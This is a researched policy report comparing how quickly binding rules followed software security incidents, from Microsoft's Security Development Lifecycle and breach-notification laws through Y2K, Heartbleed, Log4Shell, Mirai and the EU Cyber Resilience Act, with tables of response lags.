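In 2004 Microsoft's leaders authorised a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how it works. Engineers list the ways someone could attack a planned product and design defences against them. They scan the code with automated tools, feed the program malformed input to see whether it fails, and review risky code by hand. A security team from outside the product group then does a final review before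 release. The process became mandatory for any Microsoft product that handled personal data, connected to a network or was meant for use in organisations, although games for very young children were exempt.

Microsoft's internal rule looks a lot like regulation, with compulsory training, a written standard and independent inspection. Because Microsoft was so dominant, the rule also covered much of the world's software. But Microsoft wrote and enforced it, and could drop it.

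The early results were good. Windows Server 2003 was the first operating system built with most of the process. Microsoft reported that it needed 9 serious security bulletins in its first 320 days on sale, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 Server. Microsoft put the drop in serious flaws over a full year at 63%. The new version of the web server that Code Red had attacked needed only one bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default.

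There are reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. They come from the company, and they count the flaws people found, which depends on how hard people looked. Lipner and Howard also compare equal periods before and after security reviews of two older products, but discoveries of new flaws might have fallen anyway as those products aged. Windows Server 2003 still contained the flaw that Blaster exploited.

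Lipner and Howard themselves called conclusive claims "premature". The National Security Agency later reported that the number of recorded flaws in Microsoft products had declined since the company adopted the process. The process probably reduced serious flaws, but nobody can say how much of the drop it caused.

It is less clear whether the reform lasted. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. The key dated from 2016 and should no longer have worked. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage, but had not finished an automatic system to do it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, called the company's security culture "inadequate" in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) and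 found that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. The board also judged Microsoft against Gates's memo and concluded that it had "drifted away from this ethos", as GeekWire reported.

The development process still existed in 2022, and it originally covered software that customers ran themselves, not cloud services, so the 2023 intrusion does not prove that it failed. But Gates had promised to put security first, and no outside inspector was responsible for checking whether the company still did.

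### What federal law covered

By 2003 US federal law imposed security duties on three main groups, the first of which was the government itself. One agency had set security standards for unclassified federal systems since the late 1980s, and the Federal Information Security Management Act of December 2002 required every federal agency to run a security programme and report on it each year.

A 1996 health insurance law, HIPAA, led to a security rule that most insurers and hospitals had to follow from April 2005. A 1999 banking law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, led to a rule on protecting customer data that applied to many financial firms from May 2003.

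Congress attached the health and finance duties to laws that were mainly about keeping health insurance between jobs and letting banks merge with insurers. Neither duty followed a famous breach, so neither has a response lag in this report's sense. Even after the statutes passed, the rules took about three and a half years to come into force in finance and more than eight in health.

These laws left out most retailers, employers and data brokers, and all software makers as such. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, already had some authority over them because it could act against firms that misled the public. In August 2002 Microsoft settled the agency's case about security claims for Passport, its online login service, and agreed to outside audits every two years. That order was binding, but it covered one service and was based on what Microsoft had told its customers,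 so a company that promised less faced less risk of a similar case.

### California's payroll breach

In April 2002 a hacker got into a California state database holding the names, Social Security numbers and payroll details of about 265,000 state workers. The state took a month to notice and another two weeks to tell the workers, according to Washington Technology's *Infotech and the Law* (2003). The breach became public on 24 May, when The Sacramento Bee (2002) reported it. The victims included the governor, Gray Davis (Los Angeles Times, *Cyber Crime Fighters Escape Funding Cut*), and some state legislators, according to the law firm Littler.

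The breach may have done no direct harm, since officials were fairly sure that the hacker had not taken any data, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Identity Theft Precautions for California State Employees* (2002). But the delay was easy to resent, because a thief with a stolen Social Security number can try to borrow money in its owner's name, and an owner who knows about the theft can at least watch for such loans.

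California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002), a notification law that Davis signed on 25 September, took effect on 1 July 2003. It required state agencies, and any person or business that did business in California, to tell Californians if an unauthorised person had obtained, or had probably obtained, their unencrypted personal information. The police could ask for a delay during an investigation.

The law gave firms a reason to encrypt their data, since they did not have to report the loss of encrypted records, but it did not require anyone to keep hackers out.

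### Why disclosure spread and security duties did not

The law affected companies well beyond California from the start because, as InformationWeek pointed out, most midsize and large companies had customers there. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians by letter that criminals had obtained their records. People elsewhere asked whether they were affected too, and ChoicePoint soon notified about 110,000 more.

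Many states passed similar laws over the next two years. Each new law led to more breach announcements, which gave legislators in the remaining states more incidents to respond to. The last two states, South Dakota and Alabama, passed theirs in March 2018, six months after the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a very large breach.

A duty to disclose breaches is also easier to write and enforce than a duty to keep systems secure. A court can establish whether a company sent a letter, but to judge whether its systems were secure, it needs a standard and someone competent to apply it. The 1838 steamboat law failed partly because it lacked both. States did not need to hire inspectors to enforce notification, and most companies had less reason to fight it because it costs a firm little until it has a breach.

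Software makers also argued that flaws were unavoidable. Route Fifty reported that a senior Microsoft engineer told an audience in Washington he did not believe anyone could create a secure computer system, because people build systems more complex than they can understand. That is a good argument against punishing a company for every flaw, but a weaker one against requiring a careful process. By 2005 Microsoft had published a description of such a process and was applying it to most of its own products. Legislators could have used it as a model, but the US imposed no general duty of this kind before 2020.

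Data security duties spread to some extent. California passed a law in 2004 requiring businesses to use "reasonable" security for personal data, and about half the states had similar laws by 2018. These laws were usually vague, and they applied to the companies that held the data, not those that wrote the software.

Breach notification laws seem to have reduced identity theft a little. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared complaints filed with the Federal Trade Commission across states that adopted these laws at different times between 2002 and 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. An earlier version of their study, with fewer years of data, had found no significant effect.

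The true effect could be somewhat larger, because people who receive a warning letter may be more likely to notice and report a theft. But breach laws can't prevent the many identity thefts that start with a stolen wallet or a dishonest acquaintance.

The table gives the lags for all three cases. The lag for the worms of 2001 starts with Nimda, the later of the two.

| Start event | Already in place | Stage reached | Lag |
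|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 2 November 1988 | No response body | CERT, a voluntary measure, November 1988 | 12 days |
| Morris worm, 2 November 1988 | 1986 computer crime law | Existing law enforced against Morris, May 1990 | 560 days |
| Morris worm, 2 November 1988 | No duty on software makers | General US security duty on software makers | None by the end of 2019, so more than 31 years |
| Nimda, 18 September 2001 | Small security team at Microsoft | Gates's memo, a voluntary measure, January 2002 | 119 days |
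| Nimda, 18 September 2001 | Small security team at Microsoft | Permanent company process authorised, 2004 | About 2 years 6 months |
| California payroll breach, public 24 May 2002 | State privacy laws without a duty to notify | Notification law signed, September 2002 | 124 days |
| California payroll breach, public 24 May 2002 | State privacy laws without a duty to notify | Notification law in force, July 2003 | 403 days |
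| California payroll breach, public 24 May 2002 | State privacy laws without a duty to notify | Laws signed in all 50 states, March 2018 | 15 years 10 months |

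## Why was Y2K fixed before anything went wrong?

Between the Morris worm and Code Red, companies and governments made extensive repairs to the world's computers, mostly before the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, could cause serious harm. The problem arose because computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers recorded only the last two digits of the year, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. They assumed that newer systems would replace theirs long before 2000.

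Many of those programs were still running in the 1990s. A typical bank computer held 31 December 1999 as 991231. The next day would be 000101, which many systems would read as 1 January 1900. For a five-year loan made in 1995, a program that subtracted the first year from the last would get:

00 − 95 = −95 years

Errors like this could corrupt interest payments, pensions and due dates, or crash the program.

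### From warnings to orders

Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about two-digit years in print in 1971 and 1979. Few people acted, understandably, because companies in 1979 expected to scrap their software before 2000. The problem became widely known after 6 September 1993, when the trade paper Computerworld published "Doomsday 2000" by Peter de Jager, a consultant in Canada.

In June 1996, the FFIEC, a joint council of US bank supervisors, told the industry to act. Its statement, *The Effect of Year 2000 on Computer Systems* (1996), cited industry estimates that only 30% of financial institutions were working on the problem. It recommended that banks finish reprogramming by the end of 1998 to leave a full year for testing. The statement carried no penalties, but the supervisors inspected banks regularly and could already order them to stop unsafe practices.

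On 17 November 1997, the Federal Reserve announced its first Y2K enforcement action, an order against Putnam-Greene Financial Corporation, a Georgia company that owned three banks (Federal Reserve, 1997).

General standards for banks came almost a year later, on 15 October 1998, according to Financial Services Regulatory Report's *Year 2000 Bank Examinations*. The supervisors based them on a 1991 law and skipped the usual period for public comment. Under the *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Year 2000 Standards for Safety and Soundness* (OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS, 1998), a supervisor could give a lagging bank 30 days to produce a repair plan. If the bank failed to produce or follow an acceptable plan, the supervisor could issue an order enforceable in federal court, and the bank could face fines.

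Banks had to have nearly finished testing their own critical systems by 31 December 1998, only 77 days after the standards came out, so most of the work must have started earlier, in response to the guidance or on the banks' own initiative. The standards mainly gave supervisors a faster way to deal with banks that had fallen behind. American Banker's *OCC, FDIC Move Against Banks Said to Be Lagging* counted formal actions against at least a dozen institutions. One agency had taken informal action against several hundred of the roughly 2,600 institutions it oversaw. In December 1998 the Federal Reserve ordered the board of one New Mexico bank to meet every two weeks about Y2K and report every month.

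### Disclosure and protection from lawsuits

Most other companies had no supervisor who could inspect their computers. But those with public investors already had to disclose important risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and in October 1997 its staff reminded them that this included Y2K. The SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998) reported that the phrase "Year 2000" appeared in 10% of annual reports filed in early 1997, 25% of quarterly reports filed after the reminder, and 70% of annual reports filed after a more specific reminder in January 1998.

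Many of these companies disclosed little that was useful to investors. In August 1998 the Commission therefore said it expected them to cover their readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans. As with California's later breach law, companies had to report a problem but did not have to fix it.

On 4 February 1998, President Clinton created a council to coordinate work on the Y2K problem. The order establishing it, the White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), directed federal agencies to give the problem their highest priority. It directed agencies only to "cooperate" with private operators of banks, telephones and electricity, and gave them no new power over those operators.

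Congress passed three main laws on Y2K. The first, the *Examination Parity and Year 2000 Readiness for Financial Institutions Act* (1998), let supervisors inspect the outside firms that ran computers for savings institutions and credit unions. The other two reduced companies' legal risk. The *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) made it harder to sue a company over an honest but mistaken statement about Y2K, and let competitors work together on repairs without breaking antitrust law. The *Y2K Act* (1999) limited damages in many Y2K lawsuits, though not in cases of injury or death.

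Congress reasoned that fear of lawsuits was stopping firms from sharing what they knew and discouraging skilled people from doing repair work. That was plausible in 1998. The 1999 act is less likely to have affected many repairs, since it came less than six months before the deadline. None of the three laws required an ordinary company to fix its computers.

| Step | Date | Time since the Computerworld article | Days left before 2000 |
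|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisors' guidance | June 1996 | 2 years 9 months | About 1,300 |
| SEC staff reminder on disclosure | 8 October 1997 | 4 years 1 month | 815 |
| First binding order against a bank company | 17 November 1997 | 4 years 2 months | 775 |
| Presidential order to federal agencies | 4 February 1998 | 4 years 5 months | 696 |
| Law on banks' computer suppliers | 20 March 1998 | 4 years 6 months | 652 |
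| General standards for banks, in force | October 1998 | 5 years 1 month | About 440 |
| Information-sharing law | 19 October 1998 | 5 years 1 month | 439 |
| Law limiting lawsuits | 20 July 1999 | 5 years 10 months | 165 |

The first binding order came about 26 years after Bemer's first article. There is no response lag in the usual sense, because the order came before any failure that could count as a first visible incident. Some Y2K disruptions had occurred by then or soon afterwards, and 44% of responding companies had already had them in an industry survey that the SEC cited in August 1998. But none was harmful or famous enough to become a focusing event.

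Many of the Y2K arrangements were temporary. The Senate's special committee disbanded in February 2000, the antitrust exemption ended in July 2001, and the power to inspect credit unions' suppliers lapsed at the end of that year.

### What made early action possible

Four features of Y2K helped people act without a disaster.

The first reason was a fixed deadline, the year 2000, which nobody could dispute or lobby to postpone. The deadline did little good while it was far away, and for two decades it may even have encouraged delay. It began to help when the time left was about as long as the repairs would take.

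Engineers could also test for the fault by setting a system's clock forward to 1 January 2000. Passing the test did not guarantee that every connected system would work, but it was much better evidence than anyone could get about security, where a program may seem sound until an attacker finds the flaw. These tests also gave bank supervisors something specific to ask for.

Each system had an identifiable owner who stood to lose if it failed. A bank that could not calculate interest would suffer before almost anyone else did. With worms, by contrast, much of the damage fell on the software makers' customers. Banks depended on outside suppliers, so supervisors made them check those suppliers' progress and plan in case a supplier failed.

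Some regulators already had authority over their industries. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) concluded that there was too little time for top-down regulation except in industries that were already highly regulated, such as finance. It gave small chemical producers as an example of an industry that was not highly regulated.

Banks faced binding orders two years ahead because regulators already had the authority to issue them, but that doesn't explain why the rest of the economy also got through Y2K. Self-interest probably mattered more there, helped by pressure from customers and trade associations. Telephone companies, banks and power companies checked on one another because each depended on the others.

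### Was the spending needed?

The US Commerce Department estimated that American governments and businesses spent about $100 billion on Y2K. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. When 1 January 2000 came, very little went wrong. Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, a US spy satellite system worked poorly for a while, and Hong Kong's futures exchange had an outage. Engineers fixed most of the problems quickly.

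John Koskinen, who chaired the president's council, argued in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the date change caused little disruption because the repairs had worked. The Senate Special Committee also judged the spending necessary, though it was partly judging its own campaign. But the economist John Quiggin concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was unproductive or at least misdirected.

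The sceptics' best-known evidence is that Russia, China and small African nations spent little and had few problems, as the Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* pointed out. The research company IDC estimated worldwide overspending at $70 billion, Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission replied that IDC was relying on places like Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on computers.

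That reply is fair, and there are other reasons to distrust the comparison. Countries that started late could use tools and experience that Americans had already paid for. Many owners set their systems' clocks back, which postponed the problem. Others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on hand. Governments also had little reason to admit to failures. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported none, although reliable news services reported many incidents there.

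Italy and Spain were rich industrial countries that, according to most analysts, spent less per person on Y2K repairs than the United States, and neither suffered a disaster. They were less computerised, but perhaps not by enough to account for the whole difference in spending.

There is also evidence of waste within the United States. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips embedded in other equipment to fail. Testing in late 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Some of the money for finding bad chips was spent on a problem that barely existed, although nobody could have known this without testing some of them. Quiggin recalled 25 years later in *Y2K* that a US report on the programme had concluded that small businesses would have done best to wait and fix whatever broke.

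Quiggin also noted that almost no peer-reviewed research had weighed the costs of Y2K repairs against their benefits, so any judgment about whether they were worthwhile is partly guesswork. Repairing the big connected systems in banking, government and utilities was probably worthwhile because many failures at once would have been hard to fix quickly, but much of the other spending probably wasn't. The $100 billion also overstates the cost of the scare, since some of it paid for new equipment that companies would have bought a few years later anyway.

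### Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer

Legislators have also acted on warnings in other fields. For example, they passed AI laws before the agent incidents of 2026. Two older cases show what happens when some of Y2K's advantages are missing.

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, issued guidelines that banned some experiments and set four levels of physical containment for others. A laboratory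 that broke the guidelines could lose its grant.

The NIH issued the guidelines 23 months after the biologists' appeal, although there had been no known illness or escape. Unlike Y2K, the danger had no fixed date, and in 1975 nobody had a good way to test how dangerous the experiments were. But a laboratory was responsible for each experiment, and the NIH could attach conditions to its grants without asking Congress. It probably also helped that the scientists who would have to follow the rules had asked for them.

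Because the guidelines relied on grants, private companies did not have to follow them, although many chose to. Bills in Congress to cover these companies failed in 1977 and 1978. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence of low risk accumulated, but an amended version still applies.

Protecting the ozone layer took much longer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. American regulators banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, before anyone had seen a hole in the ozone layer. The Food and Drug Administration used its existing powers, and the Environmental Protection Agency used a 1976 law on chemicals.

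No regulator could do the same for the whole world, and manufacturers disputed the science for years. In March 1985, countries signed a convention that committed them to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs. That May, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts, on 16 September 1987, and it came into force on 1 January 1989.

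The treaty therefore came 13 years after the hypothesis but only 28 months after the report of the hole. The hole was only one reason for the change, since talks were already under way and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had dropped its opposition in 1986 as substitutes became more promising. When governments signed, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. Still, the treaty followed visible damage, so the 1978 spray-can ban is the better example of acting on a warning alone.

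In all three cases, the earliest binding rules came mainly from bodies that already had power over the people who needed to change. Where no such body existed, rules came much later or not at all.

| Case | Fixed date | Testable fault | Identifiable owner | Standing authority | Lag from warning to binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Yes | Yes | Yes, whoever ran the system | Yes in finance; little elsewhere | 26 years from Bemer's article; 4 years 2 months from Computerworld's |
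| Recombinant DNA | No | Not in 1975 | Yes, each laboratory | Yes, over laboratories with NIH grants | 23 months to the NIH guidelines |
| Ozone layer | No | Only through years of research | Yes, a fairly small number of CFC producers | In some countries; none worldwide | About 4 years to the US spray-can ban; 13 years 3 months to the treaty's signing |

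## Why did Heartbleed take ten years to reach binding law?

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code that websites, phones and office equipment used to keep passwords and payments secret. It became public on 7 April 2014. Unlike Y2K, which had a fixed date and an owner for every faulty system, Heartbleed had no date, and nobody clearly owned the faulty code. OpenSSL was open source, meaning that anyone could read, use and change it. Only one developer worked on it full time, and the project received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some income from contract work.

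Technology companies that relied on OpenSSL set up a fund 17 days after Heartbleed was disclosed. The European Union (EU) took ten and a half years to adopt a general law on the security of software like OpenSSL in commercial products, and the law's main duties don't apply until December 2027.

### A missing check

Two computers with a secure connection can test whether it is still open by exchanging a "heartbeat". One sends a short message and states how long it is, and the other sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send a one-character message, claim it was about 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever was next to it in the other computer's memory.

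New Zealand's NCSC (2014), a government cyber security centre, warned on 9 April that the memory exposed by Heartbleed could include secret keys, user names, passwords and private messages. Code for exploiting the flaw was already public. About 17% of the web's secure servers, or half a million, were thought to be vulnerable.

OpenSSL's developers released a fix on the day the flaw became public. *The Heartbleed Bug*, a website by one of the teams that found the flaw, explained that equipment makers and software vendors then had to adopt the fix, and service providers and users had to install it. Most popular websites did so quickly, but far fewer replaced the secret keys that an attacker might already have copied. University researchers found that, a month later, only about 10% of vulnerable sites had replaced their security certificates.

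### The industry fund

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative on 24 April. The foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* (2014) lists 12 technology companies as founding backers: Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Intel, IBM, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, VMware, Dell, Fujitsu, Rackspace and NetApp. Each company pledged $100,000 a year for three years, according to IAPP's *After Heartbleed, Tech Giants Fund Open-Sourced Projects*. "Sometimes it takes a crisis to do the right thing," the foundation's director said in Internet News' *Linux Foundation Comes to the #Heartbleed Rescue* (2014).

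The Linux Foundation (2014) announced that Adobe, Bloomberg, HP, Huawei and Salesforce had joined the Core Infrastructure Initiative in May. The fund's first grants went to OpenSSL and two other widely used projects, and it also paid for an outside audit of OpenSSL's code. By then the fund had reached $5.4 million, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). Hitachi and NEC joined in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Core Infrastructure Initiative Adds New Members* (2014).

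This was a lot of money for OpenSSL, which could now pay two full-time developers, but very little for the donors. The fund also depended on its members to pick the right projects out of many thousands. No company had to contribute or check the free code it used.

The fund continued, in a sense, after 2020, when the Linux Foundation replaced it with the Open Source Security Foundation, a larger body that companies also pay for voluntarily.

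### Who was there to regulate?

OpenSSL's developers gave it away and promised nothing about its quality. Fining them would have punished the few people doing the work and might well have ended the project. Help Net Security's *Tech giants back initiative for funding crucial open source projects* quotes a project representative who complained that the companies and governments using OpenSSL "take it for granted".

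But the lack of an obvious vendor explains only part of the delay, because many companies sold products that contained OpenSSL. CERT/CC (2014), the response team founded after the Morris worm, listed Aruba Networks and Attachmate among the affected vendors. Lawmakers could have made those vendors responsible for the free components they used, as the EU later did.

The lack of a regulator probably mattered more. Officials acted quickly where they already had authority. Within three days, US bank supervisors told banks to patch their systems. But the Department of Homeland Security lost several days getting permission to scan federal agencies' networks for the flaw. In October 2014 the White House budget office told agencies to allow regular scans. No official had similar authority over software in general, and no bill pending in Congress could have created it.

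Heartbleed also did little visible harm that could build support for a bill. In the clearest early case, a thief took about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. Security researchers later linked Heartbleed to the theft of 4.5 million patients' records from an American hospital company, but most victims of a stolen password never learn how the thief got it. By contrast, Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people, and their doctors could name the product. The fix for Heartbleed arrived before most people had heard of the danger, which made the problem look solved.

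### Log4Shell

The same problem returned on 9 December 2021, when a flaw called Log4Shell became public. It was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events. Volunteers maintained Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation, another non-profit.

If a program used Log4j to record text containing a specially written web address, Log4j could contact that address and run the code it found there. An attacker could take over a computer by typing one line into a login form or a game's chat box. The flaw was worse than Heartbleed, which let attackers read memory but not run their own code. It was also harder to fix, because many companies did not know which of their products contained Log4j.

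The US government was better prepared for the Log4j flaw. Eight days after it became public, the government's cybersecurity agency ordered civilian federal agencies to patch or disconnect vulnerable systems, using powers that Congress had granted since Heartbleed. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission warned companies that it could take legal action if they failed to protect consumers' data from the flaw. Both steps were aimed at organisations that used Log4j, and neither required companies to check the components in the software they sold.

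The Cyber Safety Review Board reported in July 2022 that vulnerable copies of Log4j would probably remain in use for a decade or longer. One federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw, but the board knew of no major Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, so lawmakers again had a serious warning without a disaster. Two senators introduced a bill that September to make the cybersecurity agency assess open-source risks in government systems, but that Congress did not pass it. Industry again offered money, this time through a $150 million plan with about $30 million pledged at the start.

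### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU was already preparing a law when Log4Shell appeared. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had announced a Cyber Resilience Act in September 2021, and the Commission proposed it on 15 September 2022.

The act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems, but exempts some products that have their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. Manufacturers have to assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Most can assess their own products, but some important and critical products need outside assessment. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger.

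Open-source developers objected to the first draft. It exempted free software developed "outside the course of a commercial activity", but its definition of commercial activity was so broad that it could cover projects that sold technical support or received money from companies. The developers feared that volunteers and foundations would take on a manufacturer's duties for code they gave away. In April 2023 a group of organisations, including Linux Foundation Europe, asked the EU to change the text.

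Legislators largely accepted the complaint. Under the final act, someone who only contributes code to a project has no duties as a manufacturer. A foundation that gives sustained support to software intended for commercial use is an "open-source software steward", which must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators but cannot be fined under the act. A company that puts free code into its product must check that the code does not make the product insecure. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the code's maintainers and share any fix it develops.

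This was a sensible solution to the problem OpenSSL posed in 2014. The duty falls on companies that earn money from the code and can afford to check it, and their fixes go back to everyone else who uses it. The act would not have covered every victim of Heartbleed, because it regulates products and many of the vulnerable servers belonged to websites, which fall under other EU security laws, if any.

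Negotiators reached a deal in November 2023, and the EU signed the act on 23 October 2024. The law firm Heuking's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but with long transition periods. Manufacturers' first duty, reporting, began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

### The first months of reporting

Reporting did begin on time. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced the start on 11 September, and the online platform for reports opened the same day. A manufacturer must report when it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

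- An early warning within 24 hours.
- A fuller notification within 72 hours.
- A final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident.

The duty also covers products already on sale, which matters because old products are often the least secure. Open-source stewards do not have to report until December 2027, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

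There is little evidence yet of what the reports have achieved. In its first assessment, in November, the German government said that reporting was working but that testing bodies and capacity still needed attention, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). ENISA's first report on trends is not due until September 2028. A working platform shows that companies can report, but not that they report everything they should or that products have become safer.

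Preparation for the later duties looks worse. Bitkom's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), published the day before the reporting duty began, reported that only three in ten companies were prepared. Bitkom represents Germany's digital industry, which has an interest in more time and help, but the government was late too. Rules on approving testing bodies applied from 11 June 2026, and the German government's draft law to carry out the act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/2847* (2026), asked for urgent treatment to avoid EU legal proceedings over that deadline.

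Balling (2026) reports in *Bundestag stimmt über Gesetzentwurf zur Cybersicherheit ab* that parliament scheduled its vote on the draft for 15 October. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Cyberresilienz-Gesetz* that the Federal Office for Information Security was to become the German regulator and get 141 posts. By the time of that report, two of the act's start dates had passed.

The Cyber Resilience Act is still due to apply in full in December 2027. The security company ONEKEY told manufacturers to expect that date just over a year beforehand, in *In gut einem Jahr gilt der Cyber Resilience Act in vollem Umfang*. But Bitkom (2026) complained in August that technical standards and certification procedures were missing, and DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, has called for a longer transition. The EU postponed similar security rules for wireless devices from August 2024 to August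 2025 because the standards were not ready, so another delay would not be surprising.

### How much was due to Heartbleed?

Heartbleed probably had little influence on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. When the Commission proposed the act, its examples included WannaCry, a 2017 worm that spread through a Windows flaw, and a 2021 attack through software from the company Kaseya that closed hundreds of Swedish supermarkets. Both involved commercial products and caused visible disruption. EU governments had also called for security rules for connected devices in 2020.

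Heartbleed had a more direct effect on a smaller EU programme. After the bug, Members of the European Parliament secured €1 million to check the free software that EU institutions used. Heartbleed also made the weakness of volunteer projects widely known, and the duty to check free components fits that concern well. But Log4Shell had exposed the same weakness only nine months before the proposal, and even that was too late to explain why the Commission started work.

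The EU would most likely have passed a similar act at about the same time without Heartbleed. The ten and a half years therefore measure how long the problem went without a general law, rather than how long legislators took to respond to Heartbleed. If a rule counts only when the incident helped cause it, Heartbleed is arguably still a censored case for software makers, meaning only a minimum lag is known.

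### Mirai and connected devices

Concern about connected devices had grown after the Mirai attacks of 2016. Mirai was a program that took over internet cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying about 60 common factory user names and passwords. On 21 October, attackers used the devices to send a flood of traffic to Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Twitter, Netflix and many other services became hard to reach for much of the day.

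Investigators soon traced many of the devices to parts from Xiongmai, a Chinese manufacturer. Within days it announced a recall of some products sold in the United States. The fault was also easy to describe. A company had shipped many devices with the same password, and some owners could not change it. A legislator could ban that practice without defining secure software in general, and an inspector could check compliance by looking at the device.

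California acted first, with a bill on connected devices that a state senator introduced in February 2017 and the governor signed on 28 September 2018. From January 2020, manufacturers had to give devices "reasonable" security. A device that people could log in to from outside the local network met that test if it had a unique password or forced users to change the password. State and local government lawyers could enforce the law, but customers could not sue under it.

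In August 2017 US senators introduced a bill to use the government's buying power to improve device security. It became law on 4 December 2020. From December 2022 it barred federal agencies, in most cases, from buying devices that failed new standards. Manufacturers could still sell those devices to everyone else.

Britain tried a voluntary code in October 2018 and turned to legislation after too few manufacturers followed it. Parliament passed an act in December 2022, and its duties came into force on 29 April 2024. The act bans shared default passwords and requires manufacturers to provide a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will supply security updates. Importers and retailers have duties too, which helps when the manufacturer is abroad. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger.

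Having an identifiable manufacturer therefore seems to have helped, but the response was still slow. California took almost two years to pass a narrow law, and Britain took seven and a half years to enforce three basic duties. The comparison with Heartbleed is imperfect because Mirai caused an outage that millions of people noticed.

| Start event | Already in place | Stage reached | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
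| Heartbleed, 7 April 2014 | Linux Foundation | Industry fund, a voluntary measure, April 2014 | 17 days |
| Heartbleed, 7 April 2014 | No general software regulator | EU act signed, October 2024 | 10 years 6 months |
| Heartbleed, 7 April 2014 | No general software regulator | EU reporting duties in force, September 2026 | 12 years 5 months |
| Heartbleed, 7 April 2014 | No general software regulator | EU main duties due in force, December 2027 | 13 years 8 months |
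| Log4Shell, 9 December 2021 | Power to give US agencies orders | Order to US agencies, December 2021 | 8 days |
| Log4Shell, 9 December 2021 | EU act announced | EU act signed, October 2024 | 2 years 10 months |
| Mirai attack on Dyn, 21 October 2016 | No device security law | California law signed, September 2018 | 1 year 11 months |
| Mirai attack on Dyn, 21 October 2016 | No device security law | California law in force, January 2020 | 3 years 2 months |
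| Mirai attack on Dyn, 21 October 2016 | Federal purchasing system | US purchasing law signed, December 2020 | 4 years 1 month |
| Mirai attack on Dyn, 21 October 2016 | No device security law | UK duties in force, April 2024 | 7 years 6 months |

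## How did SolarWinds bring rules within months, and did they last?

On 13 December 2020 the public learned that spies had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a SolarWinds program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Customers installed the update because they trusted SolarWinds, and the code gave the spies a way in. About 18,000 customers received the update. The spies pursued far fewer of them, including nine US federal agencies.

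No regulator covered Orion, just as none had covered OpenSSL, but the US government was a SolarWinds customer and could set conditions for its suppliers. President Biden signed an order on software security 150 days after the intrusion became public. The main resulting requirement, that suppliers vouch for how they develop software, did not take effect until June 2024. The next administration withdrew it 594 days after it took effect.

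### From an order to a form

The quickest binding response came on the day the intrusion became public, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used its standing authority to require civilian federal agencies to disconnect Orion. This emergency measure put no duty on suppliers.

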